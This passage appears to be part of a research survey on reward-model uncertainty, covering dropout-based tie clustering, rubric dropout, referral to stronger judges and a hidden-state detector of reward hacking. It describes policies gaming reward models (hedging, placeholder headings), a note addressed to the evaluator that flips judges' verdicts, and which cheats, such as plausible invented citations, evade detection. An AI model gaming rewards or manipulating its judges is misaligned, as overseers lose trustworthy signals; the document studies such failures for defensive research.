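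A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and no specificity. Suppose each step up in true quality adds s points to the score, and the score also contains an error anywhere between −s/2 and s/2 with equal probability. A better response then always outscores a worse one, but two equally good responses almost never tie. Counting scores within ε of each other as tied only partly fixes this. With ε in units of s, discriminative ability between neighbouring quality levels is 1 − ε²/2 and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average peaks at 5/6, when ε is 2/3.

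If quality has only two levels, a threshold halfway between them gives a perfect result on both measures. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for a given prompt, so Viswanathan and colleagues try to find it by clustering the scores.

### How the clustering works

The algorithm takes all the responses that the policy has generated for one prompt:

1. It scores each response and then scores it T more times with dropout on. The standard deviation of these passes is σᵢ for response i.
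2. It treats each score as a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. The difference between two scores is then also normal, with mean μᵢ − μⱼ and variance σᵢ² + σⱼ².
3. For each pair, it calculates the probability that the difference lies between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is a fixed tolerance.
4. It merges responses into clusters, and two responses can share a cluster only if this probability exceeds a threshold p*.
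5. It orders the clusters by mean score and replaces each response's reward with the rank of its cluster.

Suppose three responses score 20, 14 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. The first two have a 99.8% probability of being within 10 points of each other, so they share a cluster. For the last two, which are 11 points apart, that probability is 24%, so the third response falls in a separate cluster. The rewards become 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO no longer pushes the policy from the second response towards the first.

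Viswanathan and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.02 and four passes throughout. They used 13 handwritten prompts to help choose Δ and p* for each reward model. Δ was 10 for both Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM, whose scores cover a much smaller range. The threshold p* was 0.6 for GRM and 0.8 for the others.

### Results on tied answers

The test used the Ties section of RewardBench 2, where a prompt can have several correct answers. The table gives discriminative ability and then specificity, both in percent. For each prompt, the tolerance is a tenth of the spread of scores.

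| Reward model | Ordinary score | Average of four dropout passes | Clustered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 99.2 / 42.2 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 98.1 / 44.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 94.7 / 32.0 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 93.6 / 34.8 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

Averaging four dropout passes gave no overall gain for any reward model and made GRM clearly worse. Clustering raised the mean of the two measures for all four models, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for Skywork V2 to 11.4 for GRM. However, it reduced their discriminative ability, and GRM's fell a lot.

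Clustering lowered every model's score under the benchmark's own scoring. Skywork V1 fell from 80.2 to 69.8 and GRM from 67.7 to 45.1. Much of that score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one, so a model fails the whole prompt if it gives a correct and a wrong answer the same score. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are often poor predictors of how useful a reward model is in training, and they treat reinforcement learning as the more direct test.

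### A planted preference for hedging

In their first training experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues planted an exploit by training reward models on two kinds of comparisons. In most pairs, one response followed the user's instructions and the other did not, with no difference in tone. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the response labelled as better was the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

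With 20% of such pairs, policies trained on the ordinary score got better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. By step 112, the policy trained on the ordinary score answered that it "could be a Casino possibly" and repeated "possibly" through the rest of the text. A policy trained on clustered scores gave the same answer at steps 64 and 112, naming the casino with slight hedging. Across three runs, clustering preserved most of the policy's ability to follow instructions.

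Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs favoured hedging but very badly when 20% did.

This experiment shows that clustering can reduce a known exploit, but it is poor evidence that dropout variance identified the exploit. The reward model learned to favour hedging from its labels, so every dropout pass through the trained network should show the same preference. A simpler explanation is that hedging changed the score by less than following the instructions did. A fixed tolerance set between those two amounts would filter out the hedging, however certain the reward model was about it.

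### Training with four public reward models

In the second experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four public reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets, and half were ordinary user requests. They ran three seeds at each of two KL coefficients and tested the policies on three benchmarks with checkable answers. Clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the other 14.

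The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, show what these counts include. The model started at 47.2%.

| Reward model | Ordinary, KL 0.01 | Clustered, KL 0.01 | Ordinary, KL 0.05 | Clustered, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
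| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Clustering helped most with GRM and ArmoRM, mainly by making the policies deteriorate less. With ArmoRM, and with GRM at the smaller KL coefficient, the policies still finished below their starting point. With Skywork V2, the average fell at both coefficients. One clustered run at the larger coefficient failed by answering the example questions in its prompt instead of the target question, as ordinary runs sometimes did. With three seeds, such a failure makes the standard deviation so large that a drop of 18 points doesn't count as significant.

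### What the dropout variance contributes

These results support clustering, but the algorithm uses both a dropout variance and a fixed tolerance, and either could be responsible for them. If every σᵢ were zero, the method would still find ties, because step 3 would give a probability of 1 to pairs less than Δ apart and 0 to the rest.

The effect of the variance follows from the formula. For two responses with the same standard deviation, Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, the largest gap that still counts as a tie is:

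| Standard deviation of each score | Largest gap treated as a tie |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | None |

More uncertainty makes ties rarer whenever p* is above one half, as it was for all four reward models. At a standard deviation of 6, the algorithm separates even two responses with identical scores, because the probability that their true rewards are within 10 points of each other is too low for a tie. The dropout variance can therefore only break up ties that the tolerance Δ alone would have made.

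This works against detecting exploitation. If an unfamiliar response had a very high score and a wide spread, the algorithm would tend to put it in its own cluster and rank it highest. Using ranks does shrink its lead, since scores of 0, 12 and 60 become 0, 1 and 2, but that too would happen without dropout.

In the Wimbledon example, a tolerance of Δ = 10 with no dropout variance puts Djokovic and the two women's doubles champions in one cluster. Farah and his doubles partner fall in a lower cluster with both wrong answers. The tolerance alone therefore removes some false distinctions between correct answers, but it also erases the true distinction between the men's doubles champions and players who won nothing.

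Viswanathan and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to replace each σᵢ with a constant, or with zero, and run the same tests. Their alternatives were the ordinary score, clipping, averaging the dropout passes, and splitting the responses at the median score, none of which applies a fixed tolerance.

Varying the number of passes for Skywork V1 made almost no difference. The mean of discriminative ability and specificity was 70.8 with three passes, 70.9 with four, 70.7 with eight and 70.9 with twelve. A standard deviation estimated from three passes is typically off by about 50%, compared with about 21% for twelve, so the extra passes should have helped if precise variances were important.

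However, the test of the number of passes does not match the main results. For Skywork V1 with the default four passes, clustering reaches 74.9 with a specificity of 52.5 in the main results, but only 70.9 and 43.6 in this test. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The ordinary score already reaches 70.8 and 42.4, so clustering barely changed anything in the setting where they varied the number of passes, and better variance estimates had little opportunity to help.

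The variance may also not have been small. Averaging four passes at a dropout rate of only 0.02 cut the share of prompts on which GRM ranked every correct answer above every wrong one from 83.3% to 71.6%. The three other reward models changed by less than two points. Dropping a few units apparently disrupts GRM quite badly. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that, for reward models trained without dropout, the spread "is not an exact estimate of epistemic uncertainty". They say they find it useful in practice, but without the constant-variance control, they cannot rule out that the benefit comes from the tolerance.

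### The cost of dropout passes

The experiments do settle a practical question, because dropout passes turn out to be cheap in training. Researchers have measured the following costs:

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Four dropout passes through the reward model, with clustering | About 15% more time for a GRPO run |
| Twelve dropout passes through the scoring head only | About 7% more time to score a response |
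| Ensemble of four separate reward models | 304% more time to score a response |

The first figure comes from Viswanathan and colleagues, who trained on nodes of eight H100 processors. Throughput fell from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute, with a standard deviation of about 8 in each case. The slowdown is small because most of the time in a GRPO run goes to other work, such as generating responses and updating the policy. If the four passes were added to the ordinary one and caused all of the delay, each added roughly 4% to the original training time.

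Xue measured the second figure, and two passes through the head added only 2%. Like last-layer methods, these passes don't capture uncertainty about the head's input features. The third figure, from Fu and Xue, covers only scoring, so the ensemble would slow a whole training run by much less than fourfold. Four complete dropout passes would presumably take about as long as the ensemble.

### Hiding grading criteria instead of units

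Dropout can also act on the grading criteria. Some developers score responses with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random subset of the criteria at each training step but keep at least three. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards remain comparable.

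They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, whose rubrics average about 30 and 27 criteria respectively. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, provided the training reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini (the proxy) and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the gold judge) used complete rubrics to grade responses to separate test questions.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak. The next table gives the average gold score over steps 400 to 600, followed by the proxy score, which is the gold score plus the reported gap.

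| Questions and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2 / 68.5 | 29.2 / 67.9 | 30.1 / 68.5 |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2 / 70.1 | 23.9 / 67.1 | 26.2 / 70.6 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3 / 66.3 | 18.0 / 68.7 | 16.3 / 68.8 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 / 87.6 | 56.8 / 86.7 | 57.4 / 86.9 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 / 88.2 | 47.0 / 87.1 | 43.7 / 86.9 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 / 82.5 | 36.8 / 82.0 | 37.8 / 81.7 |

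The proxy scores with and without dropout are similar in every row, but the gold scores are usually higher with dropout. On science questions at the largest size, the policy trained with half the criteria missing at each step met 55.9% of the criteria asking for comparisons, according to the gold judge, against 41.9% for the policy trained without dropout. Policies trained without dropout increasingly filled their answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content.

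Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the best-performing 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar. Removing about 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than using no dropout, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Almost every figure comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria removed twice. One run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other 23.1%, just below the 23.2% without dropout. The medical gains are no larger than the difference between these two runs, which makes them less convincing than the gains of six or seven points for the largest science model.

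### How this fits with the averaging argument

At first sight, these gains contradict the averaging argument. If the mask keeps each criterion with probability 1 − f, a response's average lead over its group is simply 1 − f times its lead on the full rubric. GRPO's rescaling cancels that constant. Yang and colleagues conclude that dropout can only work through the noise it adds. The variance of a response's lead is

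f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ² δₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the response's result on that criterion minus the group's average.

For example, one response might lead its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that noise slows learning from the first kind of lead more than from the second, so the policy has less opportunity to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion. They offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

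They also note that the calculation applies before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and this division creates a second possible mechanism. If a group's responses differ on only one criterion, the rescaled advantages match those from the full rubric whenever the mask keeps that criterion. When the mask drops it, all the responses tie and the advantages are zero, so with f = 0.5 the average advantage is half its usual size. If the responses instead differ on four criteria that always agree, they tie only when the mask drops all four, about 6% of the time, and the average advantage is 94% of its usual size.

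Dropout therefore changes the average update in GRPO, giving less weight to leads that depend on one criterion. The averaging argument still holds for training that maximises the expected reward, but GRPO does not do exactly that.

The same calculation shows why duplicated criteria are a weakness. If three criteria all reward tidy formatting, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. In the runs they compared, this raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, they trained the medical policy twice, and comparing the earlier runs changes its 2.8-point gain to a 1.1-point loss.

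Little of this applies to dropout in a reward model's network. Each criterion is a separate judgement that a developer can read, and dropping it removes one reason for a high score. A network's units don't have such simple roles, and a learned preference for long answers may involve thousands of them. Standard dropout layers also draw a separate mask for each response, which adds noise to comparisons within a group without scoring every response on the same partial reward.

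### Choosing which prompts to label

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) use the spread of predictions under dropout to decide where to collect preference labels. They train the policy by DPO and estimate the policy's own uncertainty. To do this, they add a dropout layer near the end of the network and fine-tune with it switched on, whereas most public reward models are trained without active dropout.

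For each candidate prompt, the policy generates several responses. Mehta and colleagues use the mean and spread of the token probabilities across repeated dropout passes to calculate an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how often each response would beat an ordinary one. They select the prompts with the largest gap between the highest optimistic estimate and the highest pessimistic estimate. A language model then labels a pair of responses to each selected prompt, and the policy trains on the labeled pairs.

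Mehta and colleagues tested this with three language models of up to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, including instructions for writing haiku and questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!. The selected prompts generally led to better policies than random prompts did, especially later in training. They describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could do only a few repeated runs.

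This is some evidence that, in a network trained with dropout, the dropout spread helps identify what to label. But the selection rule also favors prompts where a very good response might exist, so the benefit may not come entirely from the spread. The only comparison was with random selection, which can't separate the two effects. Gleave and Irving found no benefit from using ensemble disagreement in reward models to choose what to label.

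An error in this setting also does little harm. If the spread is wide for no good reason, the developer pays for a label that teaches the policy less than it might have. But when an overseer relies on the spread to catch exploitation, nobody checks an exploited response whose spread is narrow.

### The missing test of detection

None of these experiments measures how well MC dropout distinguishes exploited outputs from good ones. Xue averages the passes and discards their spread. Viswanathan and colleagues use the spread to find ties and report only the resulting scores and policies. Mehta and colleagues don't test for exploitation, and Rubric Dropout doesn't estimate uncertainty.

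The hedging experiment would be a convenient place to start because each response is either hedged or confident, and a program can check whether it is correct. A researcher could turn dropout on, score responses from the same stage of training, and select the incorrect ones that the reward model ranks above correct ones. If the dropout spread is a useful warning, it should be wider on those responses than on correct responses with similar scores. Matching the scores matters because the spread can grow with the size of the score.

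The preference for hedging came from the labels, so a failure on this test would show only that dropout misses an error that every pass shares. A fairer test would also include an exploit that arises from missing data. For example, the researcher could remove every hedged response from the reward model's training data and check whether the spread widens as a policy begins to hedge. Training one copy of the reward model with dropout and one without would show whether the usual practice of switching dropout off makes the spread a worse warning.

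## Sending uncertain outputs to a stronger judge or a person

Training code can respond to an uncertain score by lowering the reward, discarding or down-weighting the sample, or sending the output to a stronger judge or a person. The ensemble experiments mostly lowered the reward. Pan and colleagues down-weight uncertain samples because GRPO can amplify them. If four responses to a prompt score 1, 1, 1 and 9, the last gets an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6, so one spurious score determines the whole update. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies the KL penalty by the variance of the score, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point where reward models disagree. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty about the reward to keep a policy's outputs varied.

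The methods above can all improve a policy without anyone finding out whether the uncertain outputs were bad. Sending an output to a stronger judge or a person produces a new judgement of it, which can correct the reward, reveal an exploit or become training data. The value of doing this depends on how many outputs the judge or person can check.

### Most alarms are false when exploits are rare

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs and 1% of them exploit the reward model. An alarm flags 80% of the exploits and 10% of the other outputs. That makes 80 exploits and 990 false alarms, so only 7.5% of the flagged outputs are exploits.

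The alarm is still useful, because 1,070 randomly chosen outputs would contain only about 11 exploits. But for half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8% without losing any true alarms.

A stronger judge could screen the alarms before a person reads them. If it confirmed 90% of the exploits and misclassified 5% of the good outputs as exploits, the person would receive 72 exploits and about 50 good outputs. This assumes the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's.

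The 20 missed exploits are harder to find because they are among 8,930 outputs that did not trigger the alarm. An overseer who read 300 of those outputs, chosen at random, would find no exploits about half the time and could wrongly conclude that the alarm had missed none.

### Detection curves and review budgets

Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more exploits but also flags more good outputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of exploits caught against the share of good outputs flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good output. It is 0.5 for an alarm that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

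The AUROC gives as much weight to thresholds that flag too many outputs for any overseer to review as it gives to practical ones. The next table assumes the same 10,000 outputs and an overseer who can read 200 of them. The alarms don't rank the outputs they flag, so the overseer chooses at random which of those to read.

| Alarm | Exploits flagged | Good outputs flagged | AUROC | Exploits found in 200 reviews |
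|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm above | 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 15 |
| Narrow | 50% | 1% | 0.75 | 50 |
| Broad | 100% | 51% | 0.75 | 4 |
| None (random reading) | – | – | 0.50 | 2 |

The narrow and broad alarms have the same AUROC, but the narrow one finds about 13 times as many exploits. It also finds more than the alarm with the highest AUROC. A study of detection should therefore report how many exploits an overseer would find at a stated number of reviews and a stated rate of exploitation.

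In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) also measure the error rate among the remaining outputs as the most uncertain ones are withheld, which is closer to referral. They show that response length can easily be mistaken for uncertainty. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, token count alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 68.6%, against 71.1% for their uncertainty score. Among responses of similar length, the AUROC for token count fell to 52.4%, while their score lost only 1.8 points. An alarm on a reward model needs the same control, since one that only tracked length would flag many good long answers.

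### Referring uncertain comparisons during training

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested referral to a stronger judge on benchmarks and in reinforcement learning. Its reward model takes two responses together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary offsets that make separate scores hard to compare. The model was trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 human comparisons.

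The uncertainty comes from a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP), a relative of the last-layer Laplace method. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its input, which helps the features preserve distances between inputs. The final layer then passes the features h through fixed random weights, φ = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b), where D is the number of random features, and computes

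u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ).

Σ is the inverse of a matrix like the Laplace method's H, summed over the training comparisons. Xu and colleagues preferred SNGP to MC dropout and ensembles because it needs only one model and one pass per comparison. Adding SNGP changed the reward model's accuracy by less than one point.

When u exceeded a threshold, the comparison went to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. In the control, DeepSeek-R1 judged the same number of comparisons, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy in percent.

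| Share referred (RewardBench / RM-Bench) | RewardBench, random | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 9.2% / 10.7% | 87.5 | 89.2 | 70.0 | 71.6 |
| 24.1% / 26.7% | 88.2 | 90.6 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| 42.5% / 44.1% | 89.1 | 91.6 | 77.1 | 81.9 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, referring the most uncertain 9% of comparisons to the judge achieved 38% of the accuracy gain from referring all of them. Uncertain comparisons took the judge longer, so referring 24% by uncertainty took about as long as referring 42% at random, but it was 1.5 points more accurate.

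Referral helps less on the comparisons that most resemble reward exploitation. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong response has the more appealing style, and the reward model alone was right only 44.9% of the time, worse than chance. Referring 10.7% of all RM-Bench comparisons to the judge closed 13% of the gap between the reward model and the judge on these hard comparisons, compared with 28% on the easy ones. The reward model may often be confident when style misleads it, which would explain the difference.

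Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on about 19,000 prompts, with four responses to each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without referral. When they referred about 18% of comparisons, the win rate was 29.8% if they chose the comparisons by uncertainty and 28.5% if they chose at random. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so they overlap. The differences were also small on two other benchmarks. Referral by uncertainty may have helped the policy, but the evidence is weak, and a win rate doesn't show whether the referred outputs included exploits.

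The share of comparisons sent to the judge varied greatly with the data. A threshold of 1.30 sent over 40% of the benchmark comparisons, but only 9% of those between the policy's own outputs. The judge accepted 200 requests a minute, and Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to stay within such a limit. That would keep costs steady, but the number of referrals would no longer rise as the policy drifted, so an overseer would also need to record the uncertainty scores to detect this drift.

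They also propose, but did not test, sending the most uncertain samples to human annotators, whose labels could then extend the reward model's training data to the policy's new outputs.

### Referral between judges

Later work tests referral on fixed benchmarks, without training a policy. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. They accepted a verdict if its probability was high enough and otherwise asked GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, they referred 31% of 1,610 comparisons. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of harder problems, they had to refer 74% to match GPT-6's accuracy.

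A verdict's probability does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so this method sends close calls between familiar responses to the stronger judge or person, but can accept an exploit that scores far above its rival. Li and colleagues saw some of this effect in JEV, whose confidence detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when the two responses had matching styles, but 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate.

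In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that the quality of the first judge matters a great deal. A judge with 4 billion parameters had to refer 80% of LLMBar, a test of instruction following, to come within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. A stronger first judge, pplx-decider, matched Opus after referring 17%. Thresholds sometimes failed on new data. On RewardBench 2, the threshold chosen for JEV on a small development set referred nothing from the test set. An overseer with a fixed budget can avoid that failure by ranking outputs and reviewing the most uncertain ones, whatever their scores.

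A policy could also learn to manipulate the judges. Subramanian added a note, addressed to the evaluator, to the wrong response in each pair. The note reversed between 0% and 49% of the correct verdicts from 14 fast judges, depending on the judge, and at most 2.3% of those from the four large generative judges.

Referral fails if the second judge repeats the first one's mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of JEV's most confident grading errors. Other language models gave the same answer as JEV in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the labels. The rest are the worst cases for referral, because JEV would be too confident to refer them and a second judge would probably not correct them anyway.

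None of these papers describes a laboratory sending uncertain outputs to a stronger judge or a person while training a production model. Xu and colleagues include Amazon researchers, but their training run was a research experiment.

### Judges that write out a verdict

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-6 are generative judges, which write their verdicts token by token. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most probable token. Setting the temperature to zero resembles switching dropout off, because it makes verdicts more repeatable but hides how close the alternatives were in probability.

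Unlike dropout, sampling draws different words from one unchanged network. The spread of sampled verdicts therefore mixes the judge's lack of knowledge with its estimate that a comparison is close. This spread can also take less compute to obtain, since a single pass gives the probabilities of all possible scores at the point where the judge outputs one.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the information lost when a judge's score distribution is reduced to its most probable score. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 3, and another a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 8. At temperature zero the judge gives both a 7, but their mean scores are 5.4 and 7.4.

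Using the mean score was more accurate than using the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without written reasoning, using the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For a small Llama model, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. The Llama model's most probable scores tied on 35% of comparisons, and the right response had the higher mean in 69% of those.

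When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring, the average standard deviation of its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Once the judge has written out a line of reasoning, the verdict largely follows from it. Most of the remaining uncertainty may be about which line of reasoning to take, and an overseer can see that only by sampling several complete explanations.

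### What repeated verdicts reveal

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly measures only how stable its verdict is, which is one part of how reliable it is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates random instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt and temperature, and disagreement with other judges.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows that a judge can be stable but unreliable. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were equally consistent across repeated runs, both scoring about 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But swapping the order of the two responses changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts and 2.0% of Gemini's. A verdict that changes with the order must be wrong in at least one order, so Qwen's error rate, averaged over both orders, is at least 18%. Repeating the question in only one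 order would reveal almost none of this error.

Taking more samples can even make errors more likely. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that choosing the most common of many sampled answers increases confidence in an error whenever the wrong answer is the more probable one. For example, if each verdict has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority verdict is wrong 85% of the time with 25 independent verdicts and 98% of the time with 101.

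Disagreement among a judge's repeated verdicts can indicate that a problem is hard. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges for computer code, found that consistency usually fell as problems got harder. It also warns that a biased judge can be consistently wrong.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, estimated how much such disagreement helps in choosing which cases to refer. In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Explicit uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated scores, correlated at about 0.26 with the benefit of consulting a better source. Referring cases on this basis captured 26% of the benefit that perfect choices would have brought. The gap between the top two scores was a weaker guide, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and often gave ties. Landesberg concludes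 that random referral remains a strong baseline when little is at stake.

### A detector that looks for strangeness

Braun and colleagues also built a detector of reward hacking that does not use uncertainty at all. It reads a language model's hidden state, the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token. Their method relies on an existing technique that links directions in this vector to words the model is disposed to produce:

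1. They took 100 pairs of responses from a public dataset, School of Reward Hacks. One response in each pair games a stated measure of quality, and the other does the task. The pairs cover 33 ways of cheating, such as stuffing in keywords, inventing citations and telling the judge to give a high score.
2. They ran each response through the model and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the end of the cheating and genuine responses.
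3. They translated this average difference into words. For Gemma 4 the words included "ironically" and "bizarre", and for Magistral they included "joke" and "fake".
4. They used the fifteen strongest words to define a direction, subtracted the average direction of common English words, and scored new responses by how well they aligned with the result.

On 30 pairs not used to build it, the detector had an AUROC between 90.2% and 92.6% for the three models tested. It also worked on unfamiliar ways of cheating. When Braun and colleagues left out every example of one cheating method and tested the detector on that method, the AUROC was between 91.4% and 96.9%. Response length alone gave an AUROC of only about 60%.

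These figures come from equal numbers of cheating and genuine responses. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 92% would mean catching about 76% of exploits with 10% false alarms, which is close to the performance of the alarm in the base-rate example. Ranking all 10,000 outputs by that score and reading the top 200 would find about 44 of the 100 exploits. But reading so few outputs requires a false-alarm rate of around 1% or 2%, and 30 genuine responses are too few to measure a rate that low.

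The detector does not depend on the reward model's uncertainty, so it could flag an exploit that every member of an ensemble scores highly. But Braun and colleagues state that it misses cheats that do not look strange. It worked best on cheats that read as absurd or as pretence, such as strings of jargon and sentences addressed to the judge, and worst on plausible invented citations and excessive politeness, which read as ordinary text. They also state that it does not detect an intention to cheat, since the models only read responses supplied to them.

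They did not test the detector on a policy during training. As with an uncertainty penalty, lowering the reward for flagged outputs would favour the cheats that the detector misses. Using the detector only to choose outputs for review would not directly create that incentive.
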